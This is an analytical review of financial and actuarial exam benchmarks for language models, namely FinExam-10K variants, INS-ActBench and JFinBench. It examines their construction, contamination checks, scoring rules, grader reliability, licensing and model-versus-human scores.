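The scores on the revised questions are hard to interpret. In English, general models such as GPT-5.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 to 13 points higher on them than on the originals, which would be strange if the models needed the missing information. Dai and colleagues explain that a model's guess sometimes matches the reference answer. The scoring can therefore reward the overconfidence it is supposed to expose, while a model that refused to choose would get no credit.

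The team therefore added a version in which "none of the above" replaces the reference answer. In English, GPT-5.1-mini's score fell from 89.0 to 68.2 percent. Scores for the finance-tuned and reasoning models that anyone can download seemed to fall much less, but three of these models have exactly the same scores on both versions in each language. The team may have entered one set of results twice, so the contrast between the groups of models is unreliable.

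The most useful result comes from the explanations, where Dai and colleagues checked whether a model that chose "none of the above" had also named the missing condition. The figures are percentages of the 367 English questions.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Named the missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1 | 20.7 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3 | 29.2 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7 | 8.4 |
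| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5 | 42.5 |

A model can choose "none of the above" without noticing that a condition is missing. For example, it may assume the usual depreciation method without saying so, calculate the original answer and choose "none" because that answer isn't among the options. The multiple-choice score would then wrongly count the choice as caution. Fin-R1-7B, the smallest model in the table, named the missing condition most often, so size isn't the deciding factor.

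GPT-OSS-120B answered only 10.5 percent of the original Chinese questions correctly, although it scored 54.9 percent on the Chinese CPA exam in FIRE. Dai and colleagues attribute such low scores to a weak grasp of concepts, but an error in extracting the models' answers is at least as likely.

Models can spot missing information when asked to look for it. Lin and colleagues had a model judge whether each of 1,199 FinExam-10K questions could be answered from its text. It recognised 595 of the 599 incomplete questions but also rejected 320 of the 600 complete ones. An adviser who used it as a filter would rarely get an answer based on missing data, but would have to supply more information or dispute the rejection for more than half of the complete questions.

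## INS-ActBench: actuarial exams from sixteen associations

INS-ActBench, which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built in 2026, tests only the work of actuaries, who price insurance and value pensions. FinanceIQ and FIRE include this work as one category among many. The 12,050 questions in INS-ActBench come from the public exams and sample papers of 16 actuarial associations, and some require a spreadsheet or a computer program.

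### What actuarial exams ask

Actuarial candidates start with probability and financial mathematics and go on to insurance regulation, long case studies and practical computing. In the *Advanced Long-Term Actuarial Mathematics Exam* (2026) from the Society of Actuaries (SOA) in the United States, they answer one question in Excel and five in pen. In SOA's *Exam CFE 201* (2026), they use a decision tree in a spreadsheet to value an upgrade at Blue Jay Air, a fictional airline, then recommend what the airline should do. Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) requires R, a statistical programming language, in two papers, according to its *Using R for CS1 Paper B and CS2 Paper B*.

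One knowledge question in INS-ActBench, taken from the SOA, concerns an annuity that pays 100 at the start of each year that a 45-year-old is alive, with interest at 5 percent. The person has a higher risk of death than a standard life, but only in the first year, when the force of mortality (the death rate at each instant) is 0.05 higher. For a standard life, the SOA's mortality table gives an annuity of 1 a year a value of 17.816. The first payment is certain, so the later ones are worth 16.816. The extra risk multiplies the chance of surviving the first year, on which all later payments depend, by *e*<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.9512:

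$$100 \times (1 + 0.9512 \times 16.816) \approx 1700$$

The five options run from 1,700 to 1,740 in steps of 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough. Candidates get the mortality table in the exam, but the printed benchmark item doesn't include it. A model has to remember the figure or calculate it from the formula behind the table. This may be why all nine models that the Fudan team tested did worse on life insurance than on any of the other five knowledge subjects. Adding the table to the prompt would test this explanation.

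### From over 100,000 questions to 12,050

The Fudan team collected more than 100,000 questions and discarded about nine in ten. It removed roughly 40 percent of them for being more than five years old and 35 percent as duplicates or near-duplicates. Another 15 percent needed images, had incomplete answers or came in a format that the benchmark couldn't handle. The team then kept the three parts of the benchmark in a ratio of about 8:1:1, which it took from the exams:

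- 9,749 knowledge questions, each with one right option
- 1,149 case questions, each with at least two right options
- 1,152 practical tasks in a spreadsheet or in R

About 88 percent of the knowledge items are numerical, judging by the models' scores on numerical and other questions. The scores by association similarly imply that the SOA and the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), its sister body for property and accident insurance, supplied about 20 percent of the knowledge items and the IFoA about 16 percent. The other 64 percent came from 13 smaller associations, including those of China, Japan, India and Germany. The three big American and British associations have 58 percent of the world's credentialed actuaries, so their share of the items is smaller than their share of the profession.

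The five-year rule may let in older questions. According to the SOA's *Past Exams and Solutions*, the society doesn't release its exams in probability, financial mathematics, basic actuarial mathematics and statistics, so benchmark makers must rely on its sample questions for those subjects. Many of the life insurance samples come from exams held between 2012 and 2017, with a new mortality table and updated terms (SOA 2022). The annuity question uses that new table. If the Fudan team dated such questions by when the SOA posted them, some are over a decade old.

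The SOA also reissues old questions for its advanced exams. *Curated Past Exam Items* (2025) updates them for the current courses and repeats a question under every learning objective it fits, which helps explain why the raw collection had so many duplicates.

Later versions of INS-ActBench may be harder to build because the IFoA announced in *Past exam papers and examiners' reports now exclusively on the VLE* (2025) that it had moved its papers to a site for members and students, with guest access for two subjects. The Fudan team's ethics statement relies on the material being public, but that doesn't amount to permission to reuse it, and the SOA prints a copyright notice on its reissued questions.

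### Turning written answers into options

Most case questions in the original exams ask for written answers, which INS-ActBench turns into lists of statements so that a program can mark them. One example in the paper comes from the SOA's October 2023 corporate finance exam, in which candidates advise Blue Jay Air on international expansion.

In the first part of the question in SOA's *Foundations of CFE Exam* (2023), candidates must calculate the airline's net debt-to-value ratio for three years and describe how its financing has changed. Net debt is debt minus cash, and value is net debt plus shareholders' equity. The official answer for 2022 is 64 percent, or 349 / (349 + 199), down from 86 percent in 2021 and 96 percent in 2020.

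The INS-ActBench version offers eight statements, and a model must select the six true ones. Three of the true statements give the ratios, one gives the net debt figures, and two describe the fall in debt. One false statement misreports one year's equity, and the other claims that the airline paid out its earnings as dividends. The answer key matches the official solution.

But according to the SOA's *CFE FD Model Solutions* (2023), candidates could earn full marks for net debt whether they subtracted only cash and cash equivalents, also subtracted short-term investments, or subtracted restricted cash as well. The statements fit only one of these definitions, and the item doesn't specify which. A model that chose another would get different net debt figures, reject at least one "true" statement and score zero. The examiners gave most candidates partial credit.

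Multiple-choice options also remove some of the judgement from a question. Another question in the same exam asks candidates to recommend a leverage ratio, the ratio of assets to capital, for a bank that earns 0.19 percent on its assets and wants to earn 10 to 15 percent on its capital. Dividing 10 by 0.19 gives a ratio of about 53. Many candidates worked backwards from the target like this, and the SOA took points off because so much leverage would be far too risky. Its own answer is 10 to 12. A multiple-choice version would include a sensible range among its options.

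The team also shortened the case texts. The full text for the Blue Jay Air item has about 132,000 tokens and the short one about 24,000. Using the short version removes much of the work of finding the relevant facts, which is a large part of a real case.

Checking took four months, and the team revised 9.65 percent of the items, or about 1,160. Reviewers spent about a minute on each knowledge or case question and three minutes on each practical task. That is enough time to check an answer against the official one, but not to solve the question again. The SOA intended its multiple-choice life insurance questions of 2012 and 2013 to take six minutes each. The associations supplied the original answers, so the answer key for the knowledge questions is probably sound. Errors are more likely in the statements written for the case questions.

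### Marking to within 0.2 percent

In the practical tasks, a model writes code that fills in a spreadsheet or prints results from R. A program then compares the numbers with the reference and accepts a difference of up to 0.2 percent.

One R task gives two examiners' marks for each of the ten questions on the same paper and asks whether their average marks differ. The right method is a paired test, which uses the difference between the two marks on each question. The reference results are a test statistic of 2.86199 and a p-value of 0.018719, so the statistic must lie between about 2.8563 and 2.8677, and the p-value between 0.01868 and 0.01876. Rounded answers of 2.86 and 0.0187 pass, but a p-value of 0.019 is 1.5 percent off and fails, though an examiner would probably accept it. A model that ignores the pairing gets a statistic of about 1.20 and wrongly finds no significant difference.

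The tolerance therefore allows for ordinary rounding but excludes answers produced by a wrong method. It applies only to the final number, not to how the model got it, whereas the SOA's examiners withhold full marks from a candidate who calculates elsewhere and types the result into a spreadsheet cell.

### Three checks for contamination

The team checked only the knowledge questions for contamination because it had substantially restructured the rest. It used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the check.

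To measure exposure, the team took about 5 percent of the knowledge questions and searched Google for three 13-word passages from each. They called a question highly exposed if the association's own page or PDF appeared in the first ten results, and only 6.88 percent met that test. Since every question came from a public document, this figure mostly reflects how well Google finds passages inside PDFs. It also doesn't count copies on forums and study sites. Papers that the IFoA has since put behind a login would count as having low exposure even if web crawlers had collected them years earlier.

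GPT-5.5 scored 94.1 percent on the exposed questions and 91.3 percent on the others. Claude scored 82.4 and 84.4 percent, and Gemini scored 94.1 and 95.2 percent. These scores are consistent with groups of 34 exposed questions and 460 others. With groups of that size, the margin of error on each gap is about 8 points either way for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 13 for Claude. Balepur and colleagues found a ten-point gap on MMLU, and this test could have missed a gap that large for Claude.

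The team then gave the models the questions without their options and asked them to reconstruct the options. Scores ranged from 27 to 38 out of 100 and were not consistently higher on the exposed questions.

| Model | Exposed questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0 | 32.5 |

A model that solves a five-option question will reproduce the correct option and score 20, and it can guess others when they are evenly spaced, as in the annuity question. The results therefore show little word-for-word memory of the options. They don't show whether a model remembers a worked solution, which would help it more than remembering the options. Islam and colleagues' version is a better test of memory because it asks only for a hidden wrong option, which a model can't find by solving the question.

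The best evidence comes from questions released in the May 2026 exam round, too late for the models to have trained on them. They make up about 4.9 percent of the knowledge part.

| Model | May 2026 questions (%) | Earlier questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7 | 94.5 |

The results on about 480 new questions suggest that GPT-5.5 and Gemini score at most one point higher on older questions, and Claude at most five. These limits assume that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which may not be true because the new ones come only from associations that publish their papers quickly. Even so, memorization is unlikely to explain much of the two leading models' scores, which are above 90 percent.

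The case part also needed a check for memorization, because rewriting a question changes its wording but leaves the case behind it largely the same. SOA (2020) had already published a version of the case study that includes Blue Jay Air, and the official 2023 solution, with its net debt figures, is also public. Any memorization of this material would have raised the case scores, which were low anyway.

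### Scores against five people

Five people with actuarial training answered 300 questions offline, 100 from each part. Each person took about 20 hours. The table gives the percentage scores, with the unweighted average of the three parts in the last column.

| | Knowledge | Cases | Spreadsheets | R code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 55.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 72.7 |
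| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.3 | 43.9 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1 | 43.3 | 60.6 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.8 | 44.6 | 47.4 | 69.8 | 63.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.9 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 69.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.1 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 64.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.4 | 21.0 | 2.7 | 54.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.7 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| Five people | 84.4 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 90.7 | 83.0 |

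The Fudan team concludes that the commercial models have overtaken actuaries on knowledge but trail them on cases and practical work. Four of the six commercial models beat the people on knowledge, but Claude and Kimi did not. The people scored from 70 to 92 percent on that part, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini beat the best of them. The people had about four minutes per question on average, less than the SOA once allowed for a multiple-choice question, and more time might have raised their scores.

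Whether the people or the models lead overall depends on how the three parts are weighted. With equal weights, the people score 83.0 percent, a ten-point lead over GPT-5.5. If every question counts equally, the knowledge part makes up four fifths of the total, and GPT-5.5 scores 87.4 percent and Gemini 88.3. The team compares these scores with the people's 83.0, which still weights the three parts equally. Weighted by question, the people would score about 84.0, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's 83.6 rather than slightly behind.

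Scores also vary by the association that set the exam.

| Part and source | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: SOA and CAS | 97.7 | 98.6 | 85.1 | 32.4 |
| Knowledge: IFoA | 95.2 | 95.6 | 91.7 | 72.0 |
| Knowledge: others | 91.4 | 93.0 | 77.2 | 35.3 |
| Cases: SOA and CAS | 55.0 | 42.3 | 36.4 | 18.9 |
| Cases: IFoA | 43.4 | 57.6 | 32.3 | 11.4 |
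| Cases: others | 74.0 | 80.2 | 70.3 | 36.3 |
| Practical: SOA and CAS | 80.3 | 86.8 | 79.0 | 20.9 |
| Practical: IFoA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 50.0 |
| Practical: others | 61.4 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 16.7 |

The team attributes these differences to national regulation. That explanation fits the knowledge and practical parts, where the strongest models did worst on the smaller associations' questions, but not the cases, where all of these models did much better on the smaller associations' questions. Those cases may be shorter than the SOA's. Question type also matters. Qwen3-14B scored 72.4 percent on non-numerical knowledge questions and 35.9 percent on numerical ones. It scored 72.0 percent on the IFoA's questions, probably because few of them need a calculation.

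### Why scores fall on cases

Part of the fall from 93 to 56 percent comes from the scoring rule. A model earns credit on a case question only if it selects every right statement and no wrong one. If it judged each of eight statements correctly 93 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all eight right in

$$0.93^8 = 0.56$$

or 56 percent of questions. GPT-5.5 scored 93.3 percent on knowledge and 56.3 on cases, so its case score alone doesn't show that it reasons worse about cases. Not all case questions need have eight statements, and with five the same score would imply an accuracy of 89 percent per statement.

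The team also rescored the cases with half credit for incomplete selections, which raised GPT-5.5 to 64.3 percent and Gemini to 69.5 percent. If selections that included a wrong statement still earned nothing, the share of each model's answers that were correct but incomplete is twice its gain in score.

| Model | Fully right (%) | Incomplete, nothing wrong (%) | All other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
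| GPT-5.5 | 56.3 | 16.0 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5 | 28.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6 | 35.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3 | 28.4 | 28.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 49.4 |

The team concludes that models miss right statements more often than they choose wrong ones, but this is clearly true only of Gemini and Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.5 and Kimi chose wrong statements more often than they missed right ones, and the other two were about even. The difference would matter to an actuary because a report that leaves out a relevant fact is easier to repair than one that contains a false statement.

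The scoring rule can't explain why the models trail the people, whose scores dropped by only five points from the knowledge questions to the case questions. The people's case scores were all whole percentages, which suggests that they were scored by the same all-or-nothing rule. Their 23-point lead over GPT-5.5 is too large to be sampling error on 100 questions. Finding and combining facts from a long document therefore seems to be a real weakness of these models, though a smaller one than the fall from 93 to 56 percent suggests.

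### How much the answer format matters

The knowledge scores also depend on the format, because INS-ActBench's prompts allow only a single letter as the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.3 percent on non-numerical questions and 79.8 percent on numerical ones, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well on both. Claude may have had less room to calculate.

An experiment with an earlier Claude model supports this. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested 50 models on 100 multiple-choice actuarial questions that other models had written from Wikipedia, again asking for one letter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85 percent normally and 98 percent with its reasoning mode on. Across six such pairs, reasoning raised scores by an average of only about 3.5 points, and one model did slightly worse with it.

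Schmidt also gave models 100 questions without answer options and used a grader model to mark the responses. The best score was 87 percent, against 98 percent with options, and several leading models lost 10 to 15 points. Some of that loss comes from the subject matter, because all the open questions were calculations and only 46 of the multiple-choice ones were. Many weaker models did better without options, by as much as 20 points. Schmidt attributes this to the grader's leniency about small numerical differences. Another possible explanation is that the prompts invited models to show their reasoning on the open questions but forbade it on the multiple-choice ones.

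INS-ActBench's knowledge scores above 90 percent would therefore probably fall without the options.

### One attempt at the spreadsheet

According to the team's error analysis, most failures in the practical tasks came from choosing or carrying out the wrong actuarial procedure, and few came from code that wouldn't run. A model may open the right sheet, write valid formulas and still use the wrong discount rate. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, at the bottom of the table, are exceptions. They scored almost nothing on spreadsheets but around 50 percent in R, probably because many R tasks only require applying a standard function to a short list of numbers.

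The six commercial models score from 70.9 to 94.5 percent on knowledge, but all score between 69.0 and 71.3 percent in R. Models of such different strength would rarely score so close together unless they were failing the same tasks. Those tasks may require a judgement that people make easily, since the people scored 90.7 percent. They may also have faulty reference numbers, expect results in an unstated order or need an R package, which the prompt forbids models to install. The tasks that all six models failed are the ones to check first after the incomplete questions in FinExam-10K.

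The set-up also makes the tasks harder for models than for office workers. A model must write all its code in one reply, without running it or seeing the result. Someone who fills in a column of inflation rates and sees 290 percent will notice the misplaced decimal point, but a model that never sees its output can't. The gap between the best models and the people is 11 points on spreadsheets and almost 20 in R. Letting models run and correct their code would show how much of that gap remains.

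Actuaries have started to build such tests themselves. In *Factor In Your Expertise* (2026), the Casualty Actuarial Society invites researchers to develop a benchmark of property and accident insurance tasks, and plans to repeat the test with new models until they solve it.

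## JFinBench: Japanese exams held in 2026

JFinBench contains 321 items from six Japanese exams, all held in 2026. Sugiura and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in November 2026. By comparison, about one in twenty of INS-ActBench's knowledge questions came from the May 2026 exam round.

| Exam | Date in 2026 | Multiple choice | Short answer | Form | Essay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
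| Public accountant (CPA), first stage | 24 May | 93 | – | – | – | 93 |
| Tax accountant | 4–6 August | – | – | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Financial planner, Level 1 | 24 May | 50 | 15 | – | – | 65 |
| Bank counter services, Level 1 | May | 50 | 16 | – | – | 66 |
| Nissho bookkeeping, Level 1 | 14 June | – | 23 | 1 | – | 24 |
| Zensho bookkeeping, Level 1 | 28 June | – | 33 | – | – | 33 |
| All | | 193 | 87 | 18 | 23 | 321 |

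The tax accountant exam has 11 subjects, two in accounting and nine in tax law. The Nissho test is Japan's standard bookkeeping certificate, and the Zensho test is taken mainly by commercial high school students. Twelve items include an image, such as a diagram of a plot of land that the model must value for inheritance tax.

### What the selection rule leaves out

Sugiura and colleagues chose exams that were most recently held in 2026, with questions published as PDFs by the organisers and answer keys publicly available. If an exam has several levels, they used the highest. These selection criteria exclude the securities analysts' exam, and none of the six exams qualifies people to sell or analyse securities. Hirano's benchmark covered both jobs, but only with sample and practice questions. For financial planners, JFinBench includes the written test but not the practical one.

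The rule also keeps the benchmark small. Todo and Ishikawa's *ShigyoBench* has 8,979 multiple-choice questions from eight Japanese professional exams, including those for public accountants, patent attorneys and lawyers. A score of 80 percent has a standard error of 0.4 points on that many questions, compared with 2.2 points on JFinBench's 321. But a collection that large almost certainly includes many years of past papers, which models may have seen, and it has no questions that require written answers.

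### Building the items

Shared scripts turn each exam page into an image, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribes it, keeping tables as tables and marking where each figure appears. The check against the PDF's own text compares only how often each character occurs, so it can detect a skipped sentence but not 1,200 transcribed as 2,100 or two swapped table columns.

Next, the coding agent Claude Code writes separate conversion code for each exam. The researchers give it the file addresses and the date of the applicable law. Its code splits the transcripts into items, attaches the options and answers, crops the figures and deletes page headers. It also builds a review page that shows each finished item beside its source page.

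One of the researchers, a native Japanese speaker, compared all 321 items with their sources on these pages and described each fault to the agent in plain language. The agent corrected its code and rebuilt the affected items for another check. This took about 12 hours, or just over two minutes per item. It caught three recurring errors in early versions:

- The code had turned conditions listed in the body of a question into answer options.
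- Phrases such as "continued on the next page" had ended up in the question text.
- Some items had lost their figure, or the crop had cut off part of it.

The last error is the most serious because an inheritance tax question without its land diagram would have looked very hard, as the incomplete questions in FinExam-10K did.

Comparing a question with its source page can't reveal errors in the exam itself. On 21 August 2026, Japan's National Tax Council announced two such errors in *令和８年度（第76回）税理士試験における試験問題の誤りについて* (2026), a notice about the tax accountant exam. In a question on residents' tax, notes about the taxpayer's elder brother named the second son instead, which changed the tax the brother owed. A question on income tax also named the wrong person. The council promised to mark both questions so that no candidate would be disadvantaged.

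Sugiura and colleagues don't mention the notice. If the answer key follows the intended wording, a model that correctly answers a question as printed loses marks. If each question counts as one of the 40 tax items, the two could change the tax score by at most 5 points, and probably less because the grader gives partial credit. Sugiura and colleagues should check both items before reading much into small differences in tax scores.

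### Licences and recipes

Most makers of the Chinese benchmarks did not name a publisher or licence for their exam questions. Sugiura and colleagues list the rights for each exam, and the terms differ even between the questions and answers of the same exam paper.

| Exam | Questions | Answer key | What the download contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant | government licence | government licence | questions and answers |
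| Tax accountant | government licence | training school, all rights reserved | questions only |
| Financial planner | publisher allows reuse with attribution | publisher, terms for written answers unclear | questions, and answers to the 50 multiple-choice items |
| Bank counter services | publisher allows reuse with attribution | option letters and figures | questions and answers |
| Nissho bookkeeping | all rights reserved | training school, all rights reserved | neither |
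| Zensho bookkeeping | permission needed beyond educational use | permission needed beyond educational use | neither |

The government licence is Japan's Public Data License, the Digital Agency's *公共データ利用規約 第1.0版 (PDL 1.0)* (2025). It lets anyone copy, adapt and republish the material, even commercially, if they name the source. According to its terms, copyright doesn't protect numerical data or simple tables. Similar reasoning probably explains why Sugiura and colleagues publish the bank counter exam's option letters and figures, although the publisher's terms cover only the questions.

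The tax accountant answers come from unofficial solutions published by TAC, a training school. Each page of its solutions to the bookkeeping paper, *第76回 税理士試験〔簿記論〕解答速報*, carries a notice forbidding reproduction. For one question, TAC gives 34,000 yen as the answer and lists 60,000 yen as an alternative. A grader can accept both only if the conversion code kept the alternative in the answer key.

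For protected material, Sugiura and colleagues publish "recipes" in place of the text. A recipe contains none of the exam's words, only instructions for copying particular stretches of text from the publisher's PDF and arranging them as an item. The user downloads the PDF and runs the recipe. A program then checks the rebuilt item by comparing a short code calculated from it with the code for the original. The codes won't match if even one character differs.

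According to the licence table, 209 of the 321 items come with their answers, 55 come without them, and users have to rebuild the 57 bookkeeping items entirely. Recipes avoid republishing the text, but as Sugiura and colleagues point out, they don't give anyone permission to use it. A researcher still needs a licence or a legal exception. The recipes also stop working if a publisher removes or replaces its file. If TAC took down its solutions, nobody could rebuild the answer key for the tax exam, the only exam on which the best models still lose many marks.

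### How the grader marks written answers

Sugiura and colleagues score each of the four types of question differently:

- **Multiple choice:** A script looks for the option number on the last line of the response. If the format is wrong, a grader model finds the answer.
- **Short answer:** The grader decides whether the response means the same as the answer key, so "18 months" matches "1 year and 6 months". If a question has several blanks, all must be right.
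- **Form:** The grader compares each blank with the answer key, and the score is the fraction that match. A form can have about 40 blanks.
- **Essay:** The grader lists the key points in the model answer, and the score is the fraction that the response covers.

Forms earn partial credit, so a model that fills 36 of 40 blanks correctly scores 90 percent, but a short answer with two of three blanks correct scores zero. Bookkeeping consists almost entirely of short answers, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on tax.

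Essay scores depend most on the grader's judgement. The grader writes a new list of key points for each response it marks, so the list may vary. A response that covers six of eight points scores 75 percent, but if the grader splits the same answer into ten points and the response covers seven, the score is 70 percent. False statements lower the score only if they contradict a key point, so writing more is unlikely to hurt a model's score.

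All key points also count equally, unlike in a real exam. TAC's *第76回 税理士試験〔消費税法〕解答速報*, its solutions to the consumption tax paper, includes the school's estimate of the marks for each part. For example, in an essay on when a normally exempt business must pay the tax, TAC estimates six marks for the case of a newly founded company. The conversion code deletes these estimates. That is reasonable because they are guesses, but without them the grader cannot give a main rule more weight than a minor exception.

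The grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.1. To test it, Sugiura and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade the written answers from each model's first run. The two graders gave identical scores on 71 to 84 percent of the answers, depending on the model tested. Switching graders changed no model's overall score by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Neither grader seemed to favour its own developer's models. GPT-5.1 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 1.5 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 put it ahead by 0.5 points.

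The choice of grader therefore matters little for the ranking. But both graders are language models, and they may both be lenient towards fluent but vague statements of the law. Sugiura and colleagues don't report having a tax accountant mark the essays, so it's unclear how these scores compare with an examiner's marks.

### Three dates for the law

Every prompt states the date of the law to apply, which differs between the exams. The public accountant exam uses the law as of 1 April 2026. The tax accountant exam uses the law as of 3 April 2026, according to the National Tax Council's guide for candidates, *令和８年度第76回税理士試験受験案内* (2026). The May 2026 financial planners' paper tests the law as of 1 April 2025, because its instructions specify the law on 1 April of the previous year for sittings from January to May.

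A single date for the whole benchmark would therefore have made some correct planning answers wrong. Sugiura and colleagues print only the accountants' prompt. But Claude Fable 5 answered every planning question correctly in all three runs, which suggests the planners' prompt has the right date.

Exams held in 2026 can also test rules newer than a model's training data. Claude's developer gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2026. In March 2026, the Japanese government merged the rules on interim consolidated accounts into another set of rules and renumbered the articles. One accounting question depends on the new version, and Claude failed it in all three runs, citing the old article numbers. This error shows outdated knowledge, not necessarily a poor grasp of accounting.

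### Scores without tools

Sugiura and colleagues tested 12 models at their highest reasoning settings, ran each three times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage scores for seven of them.

| Model | CPA | Tax | Planner | Counter | Nissho | Zensho | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 73.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
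| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.5 | 60.7 | 96.9 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 85.9 | 88.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 48.1 | 87.7 | 90.9 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.9 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 80.8 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 73.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.5 | 18.5 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 72.7 | 50.9 |

The overall score is the average of the six exam scores. For Claude it is

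$$\frac{97.1 + 79.4 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 98.0}{6} = 95.75$$

which rounds to 95.8. If every item counted equally, the score would be

$$\frac{93(97.1) + 40(79.4) + 65(100) + 66(100) + 24(100) + 33(98.0)}{321} = 96.4$$

The same change raises GPT-6 Astra from 93.6 to 94.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, from 83.4 to 83.6. Weighting has little effect on the scores here, but it makes some items count far more than others. One Nissho item is worth 0.69 points of the overall score, and one CPA item is worth 0.18. A test for high school students also counts as much as the licensing exam for tax accountants.

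Sugiura and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.4 points for Claude's overall score over three runs on the same questions. The scores would vary more across different sets of questions. If each exam's questions are a random sample, the standard error is at most about 1.2 points for Claude, 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 2 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude's lead of about two points over GPT-6 Astra could therefore be due to chance, but its lead of more than 12 over Kimi is too large for that.

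GPT-6 Astra lost little accuracy at its lowest reasoning setting, scoring 92.1 percent at 4.5 cents a question, compared with 93.6 percent at 24.8 cents at its highest. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its lowest setting scored 85.1 percent at half a cent a question, higher than any open-weight model.

According to FSA results, 11,102 candidates handed in papers for the same accountants' exam, and 995 of them reached the pass mark of 70 percent. The average score was 44.3 percent. One candidate got full marks, seven scored between 95 and 96 percent, and everyone else scored below 92. Claude and GPT-6 Astra would have come second and third. Six of the 12 models would have passed, and even the weakest, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, beat the average candidate. The comparison is approximate because the exam gives some questions more marks than others, while JFinBench counts them equally.

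The tax exam is harder to interpret. Candidates need to pass five subjects, with a pass mark of 60 percent in each. Claude's 79.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra's 73.7 percent are averages over all 11 subjects, and a language model marked the answers against a training school's, so the scores don't show that either would pass. The best open-weight score was 48.3 percent. In the essays, candidates have to reproduce conditions set out in the tax laws, and the National Tax Council's guide tells them to put away books of statutes, so the exam tests recall of rules that a tax accountant would look up at work.

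### Why the models failed

Sugiura and colleagues examined every first-run answer that scored below 50 percent. GPT-5.1 assigned each failure to a cause, such as missing knowledge, misreading or faulty reasoning, a calculation error, or an answer in the wrong format. A program identified the responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer. Missing knowledge was the most common cause, and pure calculation errors were rare. In a typical failure, the model correctly stated the purpose of a legal provision but not its list of requirements.

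One of the researchers independently labelled 30 of these failures, five from each of six categories, and agreed with the program on 26. All four disagreements were about whether a failure came from missing knowledge or from misreading or faulty reasoning, so the labels matched on only six of the ten examples from those two categories. The claim that knowledge errors outnumber reasoning errors therefore needs other evidence.

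### Scores with tools

Some of that support comes from a second experiment, in which the models could use a terminal (a command line for running programs) and the web. Each attempt could last up to six hours. The models worked through a harness, a program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. Sugiura and colleagues tried two general harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, and each model developer's own where possible.

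| Model | No tools | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 | – |
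| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 81.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 |

Sugiura and colleagues found that every model improved when used with its best harness. The gap between the best model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and the best open-weight model fell from 12.4 to 4.4 points. The ranking changed little (Spearman correlation 0.87). The researchers conclude that a model's stored knowledge still helps when it can search, because the model has to decide what to look up and how to apply what it finds.

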